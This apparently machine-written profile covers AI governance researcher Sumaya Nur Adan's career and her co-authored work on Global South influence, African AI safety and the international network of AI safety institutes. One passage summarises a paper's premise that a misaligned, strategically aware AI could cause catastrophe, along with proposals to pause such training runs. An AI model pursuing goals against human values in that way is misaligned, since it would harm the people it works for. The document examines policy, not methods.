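# Sumaya Nur Adan: career and work on international AI governance

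## Education, posts and collaborators

Sumaya Nur Adan researches AI governance, which covers the laws, institutions and international agreements meant to manage artificial intelligence. She studied law and then the ethics of AI. Most of her work is about how much say countries without leading AI companies get in the rules, and how they can share in the technology's benefits without spreading its dangers. She is a research affiliate of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (AIGI), was a 2024 fellow of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), and has worked on AI risk for the British government.

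### Terms and organisations

Much of this work concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Companies in a few countries, chiefly the United States and China, build nearly all of these systems, so most governments have to deal with AI they did not make and cannot easily inspect. Some governments have responded by founding AI safety institutes (AISIs), public bodies that test advanced systems and research their risks. The British government set one up in November 2023 and now calls it the AI Security Institute.

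In *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries*, Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan (2025) use "safety" broadly to mean preventing harms from advanced systems, ranging from catastrophic misuse to bias and labour market upheaval. They use "security" more narrowly to mean protecting the integrity of the models themselves as developers design and deploy them.

Adan alone wrote the essay *The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions*, shortly before Britain hosted the AI Safety Summit in November 2023. "Global South" is the usual, loose name for the lower- and middle-income countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and elsewhere. In a footnote, Adan observes that Mexico, Turkey, Colombia and Costa Rica usually count as part of it, although all four belong to the OECD, whose members are mostly rich economies.

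Her later co-authored work tends to use "Global Majority" instead. In the glossary to *Building inclusive AI*, the Humanitarian Leadership Academy explains that the term is preferred because it puts the larger part of the world's population at the centre and avoids defining people by geography or by what they lack. The variant "Global AI Majority" comes from *Voice and Access in AI* (October 2024), the first white paper Adan published with AIGI. It means the population of countries that have little part in developing or governing advanced AI, mainly in Africa, Latin America, South and Southeast Asia and parts of Eastern Europe. The term is based on involvement in AI rather than income. It is not quite interchangeable with "Global South", which does not normally include Eastern Europe.

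Three organisations come up repeatedly in her career. IAPS is an American think tank on AI policy that runs a fellowship programme. The political scientist Robert Trager co-directs AIGI, a research group within the Oxford Martin School at the University of Oxford. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2026) describes the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which Ben Garfinkel directs, as a non-profit that combines research on AI's opportunities and risks with "field-building", which in practice means bringing new people into the subject and training them. The memberships overlap a good deal. Trager is also GovAI's lead on international governance, and Garfinkel is a researcher at Oxford.

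### From law to AI policy

Adan earned her law degree (LLB) at Strathmore University in Nairobi. *Sumaya Adan*, a short profile the University of Cambridge published before she began her master's degree there, credits her with work at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, a Cambridge research centre on threats that could end or permanently cripple human civilisation. It also credits her with work at the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants binding international rules on weapons that select and attack targets without a human decision. According to *Sumaya Nur Adan*, her staff biography at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, she argued for regulating such weapons at the United Nations on the campaign's behalf, and also researched the ethics of military AI.

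Her research topics at that stage were facial recognition, legal liability for harm that AI systems cause, autonomous weapons, and digital relations between China and Africa. They did not yet include international institutions or the sharing of AI's benefits, which later took up most of her time.

She completed an MPhil in Ethics of AI, Data, and Algorithms at Cambridge, with distinction. Her biographies give no dates for the degree, but the 2023 essay gives a Cambridge email address for her, and IAPS treats the degree as finished in its biography of her as a 2024 fellow.

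She was also a summer fellow at GovAI (listed in her Oxford biography as the "Centre for AI Governance"), where she studied international models of benefit-sharing, meaning deliberate efforts to give more countries access to AI's gains through money, technology, skills or the use of AI models. The year of the fellowship is uncertain, but it may well have been 2023, since the 2023 essay appeared on GovAI's research blog and in it she thanked Garfinkel and the legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe for comments.

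The IAPS fellowship is the only one of her posts with a year given. It overlapped with her work at AIGI in Oxford. The IAPS biography, *Sumaya Nur Adan*, lists AIGI among the organisations to whose projects she was contributing, along with the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which she had evidently not left either. Her publications also reflect the overlap, as *Voice and Access in AI* came out with AIGI in October 2024, a month before her IAPS commentary on membership of the international network of AI safety institutes.

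Her government job also overlapped with her time at Oxford. She worked in the Central AI Risk Function, a team in the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology that identifies and assesses risks from AI. Her work there covered international organisations, risk assessment, institutional design and benefit-sharing, all close to her research. According to Oxford Talks, she spoke to a seminar group called the Oxford Technology & Security Nexus on 30 January 2025 about technology transfer, aid and benefit-sharing amid AI competition. The listing gives her affiliation as AIGI, while the University of Oxford's notice for the seminar describes her as currently serving in the government team. AIGI now describes the job in the past tense, so she held it at the start of 2025 and has since left. The months she joined and left are not public.

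Her exact title in government is less certain. AIGI and the seminar organisers give it as "AI Risk Advisor", while the Foresight Institute's notice for her talk *Decentralized Safety Infrastructure for AI* gives it as "AI Risk Analyst". The AIGI biography and the seminar notice amount to a single account, because their text is almost identical, with "currently serves" changed to "previously served". Neither that account nor Foresight's comes from the department. The difference could reflect a change of role or loose wording in the Foresight notice.

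It is also unclear whether Adan is studying for a doctorate. The Foresight Institute, an American non-profit that supports work on emerging technologies, introduces her as a DPhil (Oxford's name for a PhD) candidate at Oxford who is researching decentralised security infrastructure for AI. AIGI's biography mentions no doctorate, but it is essentially the January 2025 text with a verb changed. The Foresight notice is undated but refers to Adan's work on a 2025 report, so it may be more recent. She probably began the degree and AIGI did not update its page to include it.

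A report on verification, discussed below, lists Adan under both AIGI and the Centre for AI Security and Access, and is the only source for the second affiliation. The Centre, which operates under the research non-profit Rethink Priorities, says it aims to close the gap between fair access to AI and the security that access requires. Joanna Wiaterek, one of Adan's most frequent co-authors, helped found it. What Adan does or did there is not public. Her post at AIGI is her most recent known one as of December 2026.

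Her biographers also credit her with contributions to several international efforts:

- the UN's High-Level Advisory Board on Effective Multilateralism, a panel that advised the Secretary-General on reforming international cooperation
- the UN disaster-risk office's work on the Sendai Framework, a 2015 agreement on reducing losses from disasters
- the African Commission's work on AI and human rights

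These credits don't include job titles or descriptions of what she wrote, so it is hard to judge how significant they are. Her role in a UN agency's 2025 report is much better documented.

### The ITU white paper

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies, holds an annual summit in Geneva called AI for Good. The 2025 programme included an AI Governance Dialogue among governments, companies and researchers. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) contains a white paper called "Themes and Trends in AI Governance", followed by an account of that dialogue. In the acknowledgments, ITU's staff thank Adan for leading the drafting of the white paper, with support from Miro Plueckebaum, Luise Eder and Shannon Hong. They also thank her and Plueckebaum for practical suggestions over months of calls and emails before the event, and Trager and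 his team for advice throughout. This is unusually clear evidence of her role, since for most of her joint work the only evidence is the order of the names.

The white paper has six themes. The first is AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, and it covers how fast they are improving and what governance and infrastructure they need. The second is the economy, including labour markets, productivity and the "AI divide" between countries that have the technology and countries that do not. The theme on international coordination covers the global AI summits, regional partnerships and "Track 2" diplomacy, in which experts from rival states talk without formally representing their governments. The standards theme covers technical and ethical rules, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) and certification. The infrastructure theme covers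 energy, hardware supply chains, cloud services and the distribution of compute, the chips and data centres that AI needs. The last theme, safety, covers companies' own precautions and their limits, open-weight models (which anyone can download and modify) and existential risk.

The survey covers some familiar subjects for Adan, especially the AI divide and the spread of compute, but much of it is outside her main areas. Because a UN agency published it under its own name, it is weak evidence of her own views, though better evidence of her standing. She was leading the drafting of this overview of the field within about two years of arguing in a blog post that more countries should take part in discussions of AI governance.

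### Co-authors and credit

Adan co-wrote *Verification for International AI Governance*, which AIGI published in 2025, with Harack, Trager and 24 others. They examine whether states that sign an agreement about AI could check that the other signatories are keeping to it. They consider five families of agreement, from sharing knowledge to regulating how states develop and use AI, and deliberately assume poor technical and political conditions.

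Harack and colleagues think a few years of serious effort could make rules on developing and running AI in data centres verifiable. They are much less hopeful about AI-enabled weapons. This is awkward for people who have campaigned for rules on autonomous weapons, as Adan had, though a rule that is hard to verify may still be worth having. Closer to her later interests, they find that states could already verify transfers of knowledge or chips to some degree. Such deals are limited mainly by whether the sending state can tolerate the risk of later misuse.

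The report states that its authors are listed in roughly descending order of contribution. Adan is eleventh, which suggests she played a real but not a leading part. The report also states that each author contributed ideas or writing and that authorship does not imply agreement with every claim, so it should not be quoted as Adan's own position.

Adan is listed first of 19 authors on the *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (2025), followed by Wiaterek and then the other 17 in alphabetical order, which normally means that the first two led the work. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) is by Segun, Adams and colleagues, most of whom work at African universities and research centres. Adan is twentieth of 25 on that paper, so her share in it was probably modest. She wrote the 2023 essay alone, so it is the clearest statement of her own views.

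Adan has worked with several of the same people across these publications. Wiaterek's publication list includes three works written with her: the commentary on safety and innovation, the African agenda and the benefit-sharing framework. Luise Eder of Oxford worked on the African agenda, the benefit-sharing framework and the ITU white paper. Chinasa T. Okolo, who writes on AI policy in Africa, co-wrote *Voice and Access in AI* and the benefit-sharing framework. Cecil Abungu of the University of Cambridge also co-wrote the African agenda. Trager is second author of the verification report and, as co-director of AIGI, the senior figure in much of Adan's work at Oxford.

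These collaborators also write together without Adan. In May 2025 Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo published a piece with the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, on building African capacity for AI safety and security. Four months later Brookings published the commentary by Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan. Agreement between two papers from this group is weaker support for a claim than agreement between papers by unconnected authors, because the same few people may have drafted both.

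## What Global South countries can do about AI risk, and why they might

The case for involving Global South countries in AI safety depends on showing both that they can affect how the world governs catastrophic AI risk and that doing so would be good for them. These claims need separate evidence, because a country with influence may have no reason to use it. Adan co-wrote a 2023 academic paper about influence and the 2025 Brookings commentary about self-interest.

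### Influence over catastrophic risk

In *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023) dispute the assumption, which they find in most research on catastrophic AI risk, that Global South countries can play only a marginal part in governing it. They note that researchers concentrate on the United States, China and Europe. Open Philanthropy, then by far the field's leading funder, was advertising for specialists in American, European, British and Chinese policy. The three authors state that they contributed equally to the paper.

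They are concerned with AI that outperforms the best humans at high-level tasks, makes plans, understands its strategic position, and is "misaligned", meaning that its goals conflict with human values. They assume, without trying to prove it, that such a system could plausibly cause a catastrophe, and ask which countries might affect whether anyone builds one.

The argument relies mostly on India and Singapore. This is a weakness, because Singapore is one of the richest countries in the world and is not usually considered part of the Global South. It placed third in the 2023 Global AI Index that Abungu and colleagues cite, while Kenya came last, at 62nd.

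The paper starts with the fact that governments have some control over the data centres on their territory. In 2023 India had 18 machines under its National Supercomputing Mission, the fastest of which ranked 75th in the world. Amazon and Microsoft had each announced plans for more than a gigawatt of data centre capacity there within ten years. Abungu and colleagues suggest that India could make anyone using a state supercomputer report large training runs, and pause a run if the model showed both significant capabilities and misalignment. It could also require private operators to check who their customers are.

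One objection is that leading companies train their models close to home. Abungu and colleagues acknowledge this (OpenAI trained GPT-4 in Iowa) but reply that distance matters less for training a model than for running it for users, and that data protection laws might push some training abroad. Three years later, American and Chinese companies still build nearly all frontier models. The paper also uses 10 megawatts as the minimum size for a useful data centre, whereas the largest AI sites now draw hundreds. Its evidence that sites in South Africa and Singapore meet that minimum rests partly on the size of the solar farms supplying them, which is a poor guide to how many AI chips the sites contain.

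The claim looks especially weak for Africa. According to Segun and colleagues, the continent has under 1% of the world's supercomputers and 2% of its data centres. India may yet host frontier training, but Abungu and colleagues concede that even then, American regulation is probably the main way to control American companies. A host government could inspect the site and fine a company that failed to report, which is useful but secondary.

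The claim about labour is even weaker. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to give the kind of answer people preferred. Much of the data work behind AI happens in poorer countries. Sama, a San Francisco firm that employed people in Kenya, Uganda and India, labelled data for OpenAI and reportedly paid its Kenyan workers around $13 to $16 a day. Abungu and colleagues propose higher minimum wages, more psychological support and higher taxes on the industry. These measures would make RLHF more expensive, and so make highly capable AI harder to build.

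But companies also use RLHF to make models safer, so a company that buys less of it may release a less safe model rather than no model. It can also hire labellers in other countries; those in one important Anthropic study were in the United States. And developers have since moved much of this training to feedback from other models and to tasks whose answers a computer can check, a shift the paper allows for. Better pay would be good for the workers, but it gives Kenya very little influence over frontier AI. The paper even suggests that donors could use aid and loan conditions to get reluctant governments to raise the taxes, but governments that acted under that pressure would be responding to donors' influence more than exercising their own.

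The argument about open models has held up better. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), other people can fine-tune it, which means training it further for their own purposes. By 2023, one method had cut the memory needed to fine-tune a large model from over 780 gigabytes to about 48, little enough for a single processor. India ranked second in the world for AI talent in the same index, so it had people who could do the work. Abungu and colleagues want developers who fine-tune models to assess the risks, report problems to a government agency and, where the risk looks severe, get approval before release.

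They are fairly careful about the evidence. Vicuna, a small model fine-tuned on ChatGPT conversations, reached 92% of ChatGPT's quality in GPT-4's ratings, but they note that closer testing showed such imitations copied style more than ability. Later methods did better. Meta was their main example of a company publishing powerful models. The strongest open models are now Chinese and only some months behind the best closed ones, so capable models are still available to fine-tune.

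The difficulty is that if fine-tuning takes only one processor, developers can do it cheaply in any country. Strict rules in India would then achieve little unless other countries also restrict it. Weak safeguards in India could add to global risk without giving the country the *distinctive* influence mentioned in the paper's title.

Finally, Abungu and colleagues use precedents to argue that Global South countries can influence international agreements through diplomacy. The Non-Aligned Movement pressed for fairer reviews of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Group of 77 won consensus decision-making in the UN's trade and development body. At the 2015 Paris climate talks, India led the push for developed countries to take on heavier duties, and the final agreement reflected that demand.

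Their best example is access to medicines. A 1994 trade agreement obliged countries to protect drug patents for at least 20 years, just as HIV/AIDS was spreading through South Africa and Brazil. In 2001 the African Group and its allies asked for a special meeting on patents and access to medicines. That November, World Trade Organization members confirmed that governments could license local firms to make patented drugs without the patent owner's consent. A 2003 decision let countries without drug factories import the copies.

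But the countries in these precedents had bargaining power. India was the world's third-largest carbon emitter, so a climate deal without it would have been much weaker. In AI, the United States and China could settle the most important limits between themselves. The developing countries also mostly won more freedom for themselves, through lighter climate duties and looser patent rules. Governing catastrophic AI risk would mean getting other countries to restrain their companies, which is harder.

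Abungu and colleagues recognise that the same influence could make things worse. If governments come to believe that highly capable AI is essential to their development, they may vote for weak international rules and relax their own. Abungu and colleagues therefore want these countries in the negotiations early, and want their officials to understand the risks as well as the promised growth.

Developing countries have been active since. According to MP-IDSA's *India Prepares for February 2026 AI Impact Summit*, 125 countries co-sponsored the UN's first AI resolution in 2024, and over 140 co-sponsored another on building AI capacity. The UN has also set up a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI governance. The South Centre's *Leading Global AI Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (2026) treats these as the place to connect promises made at AI summits with the UN's own work. None of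 this forces frontier developers to do anything. The diplomatic claim is still the strongest of the four because these countries have the votes at the UN, but so far they have influenced the agenda without changing the technology.

### Whether safety serves their interests

The first AI summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023, was about safety. The Paris summit of February 2025 was much more about investment, and an African summit in Kigali that year was optimistic about development, with less discussion of risk. By then, many governments had adopted roughly the view that Abungu, Malonza and Adan had worried about. Wiaterek and colleagues respond by accepting development as the goal and arguing that safety and security help achieve it.

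They begin with the consequences of failure, which they expect to fall hardest on the states with the fewest resources to cope. Their main figure is that cybercrime cost African nations 10% of GDP, or $4.12 billion, in 2021. The two numbers cannot both be right. International Finance, a business magazine, puts Africa's GDP at around $2.8 trillion, so 10% would be $280 billion, and $4.12 billion is only about 0.15%.

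The mistake appeared before the commentary, in INTERPOL's *African Cyberthreat Assessment Report* (2021), which prints the two numbers together, credits them to Serianu, a Kenyan cybersecurity company, and cites a news item. The dollar figure is much more believable, because the same report gives 2016 losses for Kenya, South Africa and Nigeria that add up to about $1.1 billion.

Later estimates are also far below 10% of GDP. They vary widely, but even the highest is under 0.2% of Africa's GDP. The Mail & Guardian's *Beating rampant cybercrime in Africa* (2026) cites an INTERPOL estimate of about $3 billion a year. INTERPOL (2026) reports that losses rose from $192 million to $484 million after 2024, while Semafor's coverage of the same new assessment gives a figure that works out to roughly $5 billion. Some of these estimates may count only reported losses.

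The premise therefore holds only in a much weaker form. Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan also cite a 2022 ransomware attack on more than 20 government agencies in Costa Rica, which they say cost about 2.4% of the country's annual GDP. This shows how badly a single attack can hurt a small state, but neither figure compares poor countries with rich ones, and both are about ordinary cybercrime. The link to AI is stronger now than when they wrote, because INTERPOL has found that AI enables 55% of reported cybercrime in Africa. INTERPOL recommends better digital forensics, police training and cooperation across borders, all of which a government could pursue without taking any interest in frontier AI safety.

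Wiaterek and colleagues also say that safety measures build trust among users and foreign investors. Their example is M-PESA, the Kenyan service for sending money by phone, whose success they attribute to institutional backing and robust security. Security surely helped, since few people would trust an insecure service with their wages. But there are other good explanations. Safaricom, which launched M-PESA in 2007, already dominated the Kenyan phone market and built a huge network of agents. Many Kenyans had no bank account and needed to send money from the city to relatives in the countryside.

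M-PESA's history can also support the opposite argument. Kenya's central bank let the service start without a banking licence, and detailed rules followed only years later. When Vodacom took M-PESA to South Africa, where more people had bank accounts, the service attracted few customers and closed in 2016. The brand and basic technology were the same, so demand and competition probably explain the different result. East Africa, where mobile money has spread furthest, is now a hub of mobile money fraud, according to INTERPOL.

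The commentary also undercuts its own point here by describing public trust in AI across the Global Majority as already high because of the technology's benefits. This suggests that people did not wait for safety rules before trusting AI. That trust may not be well informed. A national survey described in the Global Center on AI Governance's *Annual Report 2025/2026* (2026) found that around two-thirds of South Africans had a very limited grasp of what "AI" means. A scandal could quickly destroy such trust, and that risk would be a better argument for safety measures than M-PESA. The commentary asserts that clear rules attract investors but offers no data.

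The Bataan nuclear plant in the Philippines is a better example, though still a mixed one. It cost over $2 billion and never produced power. Wiaterek and colleagues blame this on planners failing to consider local risks such as environmental hazards and limited engineering capacity. They contrast it with the International Atomic Energy Agency's practice of building safety into nuclear aid from the start. The plant does stand near a volcano and earthquake faults, and an official inquiry found serious safety defects during construction. But the contract was also notorious for alleged corruption under Ferdinand Marcos, and the government shelved the plant in 1986, just after Marcos fell and the Chernobyl reactor exploded. Earlier attention to safety might have saved the money, but with so many other problems in the project, it might equally have made no difference.

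Their third premise is that taking part in international AI governance helps correct imbalances of power, because a few rich countries will otherwise write rules to suit themselves. They cite India, which promoted safeguards for digital public services during its G20 presidency in 2023. The reasoning is sensible, but a country can attend a meeting without having power in it, and India's interests differ from those of smaller countries that have no AI industry to promote. Skilled officials are also scarce, so a ministry that sends its few AI experts to summits has fewer people at home to check the systems its hospitals are buying.

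The commentary makes a reasonable case for cybersecurity and for testing AI systems before governments rely on them, but a much less persuasive one for poorer countries to spend money on the catastrophic risks discussed in the 2023 paper.

### An African agenda

Segun and colleagues give the fullest account of what AI safety might mean for one region. They define it as a scientific field concerned with the "security, ethical, socioeconomic, environmental, technical, and existential risks and harms" of frontier models. But they also discuss facial recognition in Uganda and Zimbabwe, deepfakes in elections, jobs lost in call centres, and electronic waste in Ghana, and several of these risks have little to do with frontier AI. A broad definition gives more governments a reason to care, but it also makes priorities harder to set, since an institute that has to cover electronic waste has less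 time for dangerous capabilities.

The paper's most quoted finding is that only 11 of the 41 African countries in the Global Index on Responsible AI (26.8%) showed any concrete activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability. The index comes from the Global Center on AI Governance, a research group where several of the paper's lead authors work. The test was lenient, because a country could pass on government policy, government action or the work of non-state groups alone. Only Kenya had evidence in all three categories, and part of that evidence was a passage in a digital plan calling for a future AI strategy. The data stop in November 2023, before the African Union adopted its AI strategy and South Africa published a draft policy framework, so the figure is a fair sign of a late start but should not be read as the situation today.

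The paper has a five-point plan:

- an approach to AI policy grounded in human rights, with priority for the people most exposed to harm
- an African AI safety institute
- public education about AI, from schools to ministries
- early warning systems for deepfakes and disinformation, with tests in more than 25 African languages
- an annual African Union forum on AI safety and security, with a mandate of at least ten years

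The institute is the most ambitious proposal. It would test locally developed models, study risks in the region and try to obtain enough compute to evaluate frontier models. This will be hard because, as the paper explains, a shortage of compute already keeps African groups from running complex automated tests. The paper gives no budget. The forum may be easier because the African Union's strategy already calls for an annual conference. It could bring a practical benefit if governments used it, as the paper suggests, to negotiate jointly with technology companies.

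### What followed

The University of Cape Town and the Global Center on AI Governance launched the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security on 28 September 2025, with Canadian and British public money. It is led by Jonathan Shock and Rachel Adams, who both co-wrote the African agenda. The Global Center on AI Governance describes the hub as following that paper, but the paper had come out only the month before, and a multi-year grant takes longer than that to arrange. The same people were probably working on both.

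The hub is a university research and training centre rather than the institute proposed in the paper, and neither the African Union nor any African government has given it a mandate to test models. One of its main projects so far is a register of AI-related harms to women and girls. In TechAfrica News' *University of Cape Town Launches Landmark African Hub for AI Safety* (2025), Shock calls existential risks important but says that disinformation, surveillance and effects on jobs in Africa have had far less attention. This focus is defensible for a small centre, but it leaves the concerns raised in the 2023 paper mostly to others.

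The bigger test was the India AI Impact Summit of February 2026, which Wiaterek and colleagues had hoped would combine inclusive decision-making with a renewed focus on the risks of advanced AI. Rodriguez's *Shaping a Pro-Human AI Future* reports more than 600,000 participants but finds that international cooperation still falls short of the summit's ambitions. Research ICT Africa's *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda* (2026) lists the results, which are all voluntary and include a charter on affordable access to AI resources, a platform for spreading useful applications, and a "Trusted AI Commons" of shared safety tools and tests.

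AI companies also agreed to share data on how people use their models and to work on measuring performance in more languages. Both commitments are useful to countries whose languages developers rarely test, but they don't limit what a company may build. *Reframing Impact*, the AI Now Institute's critical essay on the summits, describes their original safety purpose as diluted, first into "action" and then into "impact". That is largely right, judging by New Delhi, where the commentary's hope for inclusion fared much better than its hope about advanced AI.

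At the summit, research and civil society groups launched the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI, which has fifteen member organisations. Digital Watch Observatory's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026) lists its first-year plans: tests of AI in more languages, a classification of gender-related harms, guidelines for government purchasing, better evaluation methods, and a study of whether AI tools work for doctors. Urvashi Aneja, who founded one of the member groups, said many Global South countries were unlikely to have their own safety institutes soon. The network is partly a substitute for them. These accounts of the Cape Town and New Delhi launches do not name Adan, whose known connection to both is through her co-authors on the African agenda.

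Kenya belongs to the international network of safety institutes, and its technology envoy, Philip Thigo, called the new group "timely but also late". Amir Banifatemi of the technology company Cognizant said that companies face no penalty for being unsafe. As a network of researchers, the group cannot impose one, but governments can, at least in a small way, by refusing to buy systems that fail its tests. Aneja singled out purchasing as an important lever for Global South countries. It wouldn't stop anyone from training a dangerous model in America or China, but a health ministry can use it without waiting for a treaty.

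## Who should belong to the network of AI safety institutes

In November 2024, during her IAPS fellowship, Adan and two colleagues proposed membership rules for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, through which nine countries and the European Union compare ways of testing advanced AI. If applied strictly, the rules would probably have left Kenya, the network's only African member, without a vote.

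### How the Network began

Governments announced the Network at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. Germany and Italy signed the founding statement, but the member list the US government published in September did not include them as separate members and added Kenya. The other nine members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

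The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with the United States as chair. Its mission statement (2024) lists four priorities: research, testing, shared guidance on interpreting tests, and including countries at every level of development.

According to the U.S. Department of Commerce, American, British and Singaporean experts had already jointly tested Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta. The test covered general knowledge, made-up answers and performance in several languages. The testers found that small differences in method could affect the results. That is a good argument for a network, because a third country can't tell which institute to believe if two of them score the same model differently.

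### What the members would do together

The Network still had no secretariat, voting rules or procedure for admitting members. In *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) described it as more a group of separate bodies than a single organisation, and suggested how to organise it.

They first considered what the network should work on. A topic should be urgent and important for safety and suit the technical skills of AI safety institutes, and the institutes should be able to achieve more on it together than separately. They thought standards, information sharing and evaluations met these criteria best.

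On standards, Adan and colleagues wanted the institutes to agree on what makes a good safety framework, the document in which a company sets out the precautions it will take as its models become more capable. Many companies had promised in Seoul to publish one by February 2025, but they knew of only three that had: Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The institutes could study which precautions work and how to check that companies take them. Adan and colleagues would leave the question of how much risk is acceptable to others, because it is a question of values. This separation would be hard to maintain in practice, since judging whether a precaution is sufficient requires some idea of how much risk is too much.

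Evaluations test what a system can do and how it behaves, including whether it can help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. Shared methods would let institutes build on each other's results and spare companies from meeting ten sets of demands. But Adan and colleagues suggest that methods for testing national security risks might be best shared only among institutes whose governments already share intelligence. This would favour Australia, Canada, the UK and the US, which belong to the Five Eyes alliance.

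Information sharing involves a similar trade-off. They see little risk in sharing the following:

- lessons from setting up and running an institute
- standards for which models to test, and for what
- software for running tests
- definitions of an AI "incident"

Institutes might reasonably withhold details of a model's architecture, or techniques for drawing out its full abilities, because other developers could use them to build more powerful systems. Sharing test results would save work and inform institutes that have no access to the model, but companies might then cooperate less, and some results concern national security.

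*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share with an International Network of AISIs?* (Thurnherr, 2025) develops this into a procedure. An institute asks whether the information contains company secrets, and whether a leak would help someone misuse AI or build more capable systems. If both answers are no, it shares the information. If either is clearly yes, it withholds the information from the Network for now, though it may still tell a trusted ally. In unclear cases, which include most test results on released models, the decision depends on national priorities.

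Thurnherr's list of safe information is nearly the same as the earlier one from Adan and colleagues, but the match is not independent support, because they adapted their list from a draft of Thurnherr's paper. More usefully, Thurnherr warns that in a young science several institutes need to check some results, whereas Adan and colleagues treat less duplication as a benefit.

### Three classes of member

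Adan and colleagues wanted more countries in the Network, since AI risks cross borders and a wider group would have more legitimacy. They also worried that new members might bring less expertise and weaker cybersecurity. They proposed tiered membership, in which classes of members hold different rights and duties, as in the Financial Action Task Force, the international body against money laundering.

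| Class | Who qualifies | Rights | Duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core | Countries with an established AI safety institute or equivalent national body | Full votes, leadership of working groups, all shared resources | Join in all activities, lead groups, help run the Network |
| Associate | Countries whose government work on AI safety is at an early stage | Places in working groups, some shared resources, a seat at some decisions but no vote | Contribute to working groups, share relevant information |
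| Observer | International organisations, universities, companies and perhaps other countries | Places in particular groups or projects, some shared resources | Give expert advice, work on projects, support public engagement |

The last row has "perhaps" because the text is inconsistent. The summary and the table both list "other countries" as possible observers, but the explanation reserves observer status for "actors other than countries" and then gives representatives of governments without active safety work as an example. The intent was probably to let such governments in. The text should have been clearer, because many governments in the Global South have no AI safety programme and could not enter any other way.

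Adan and colleagues proposed a small secretariat to organise meetings and pass on information. The countries with the most developed institutes, probably the UK and the US, would hold permanent seats on it, and one to three other core members would take turns in the rest. Associates and observers could offer input. Adan and colleagues did not want the secretariat to become a separate centre of power, and thought more seats could rotate as more countries built strong institutes. Even so, the secretariat would have some control over what the meetings discussed, and the UK and the US would always be on it.

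Most of the technical work would happen in working groups. Some would be permanent, such as a group monitoring AI incidents. Others would last for a single project, which would let the Network try out new participants at little risk. Joint funding could pay for the secretariat and for groups whose members lacked money. Contributions might be voluntary at first and later follow a formula based partly on GDP. Companies and charities could sponsor particular projects, provided the Network had strong transparency rules.

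### China and the AI companies

China develops frontier AI and had shown some willingness to discuss its risks, but the United States feared that China would misuse the technology. Adan and colleagues suggest two compromises. The Network could make the Chinese government an associate, much as Britain invited Chinese officials to only some of the meetings at Bletchley Park, or it could admit Chinese researchers and institutions as observers. Their candidates include a governance institute at Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Lab, and CAICT, a think tank inside China's industry ministry. They acknowledge that CAICT has much closer ties to the government than the others, so admitting it would come close to admitting the ministry.

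The suggestion that China become an associate also changes what the classes mean. Associate status is meant for countries just beginning their safety work, but Adan and colleagues would also give it to countries with substantial programmes if core members don't trust them for geopolitical reasons or because of weak cybersecurity. Since associates can't vote, a country could have a good institute and still lack a vote.

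They would admit AI companies only as observers, and mainly to groups that need technical knowledge, such as one standardising test methods. A group setting the Network's priorities might exclude companies. Companies might also have to keep their voluntary safety commitments to qualify. These limits respond to a common criticism that the institutes are too close to the industry they examine.

Some companies already let the British and American institutes test models before release. Extending this to the whole Network would allow more institutes to run tests and give companies a single procedure to follow. Adan and colleagues nonetheless advised against it at that stage:

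- The information is very sensitive, and a leak could help others copy a dangerous system.
- Companies may want to choose whom they deal with, especially as the EU's AI Office can regulate them.
- The British and American institutes might not want to give up their special position.
- The Network has no means of making companies comply, whereas London and Washington can put pressure on companies based in their countries.

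The lack of leverage is probably enough on its own, since companies were giving access voluntarily and had little reason to give it to eight more members. But it also means that a vote would matter less than it appears to, because even a core member such as Japan would not see unreleased models through the Network. Its vote would mostly affect what the Network works on and whom it admits.

### Would Kenya have had a vote?

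Kenya was already listed as a member when the commentary appeared. Adan and colleagues mention this but never say which class it would join. By their criteria, it should have been an associate.

Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024), in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, had counted seven jurisdictions with an institute or something similar the month before. Kenya, Australia and South Korea were not among them. Araujo and Guest co-wrote both pieces, so they must have known that some of the Network's members had no institute. South Korea had announced one. According to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, Kenya and Australia had not clearly said whether they would create one.

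Mabonga's *Ambassador Thigo Leads Kenya's Participation in Historic AI Safety Network Launch* reports that Philip Thigo represented Kenya at the San Francisco meeting as its technology envoy. Opoku's *What Kenya gets right on AI governance* dates the post to March 2024. An envoy can negotiate well without a laboratory or a team of testers.

The best argument for giving Kenya a core seat is that the phrase "equivalent national body" is vague. The Network's own wording was also loose. The U.S. Department of Commerce invited experts from each institute "or equivalent government-backed scientific office" (*Inaugural Convening of International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco*, 2024), and the mission statement refers to "government mandated offices". Kenya might have met the mission statement's description, but its envoy's office does not seem to have been a scientific office or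 an established equivalent of the institutes in London and Tokyo.

Later events support this reading. The *Kenya AI Strategy 2025 2030* (2025) lists "a national AI risk and safety institute" among the projects that Kenya still had to develop, and there is no public sign that it has opened. Whitehead (2026), in *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy*, reports that a Senate committee wants AI legislation to wait until the country has a national policy. The recommendation does not directly concern the institute, but it suggests that Kenya is still working out its basic approach to AI.

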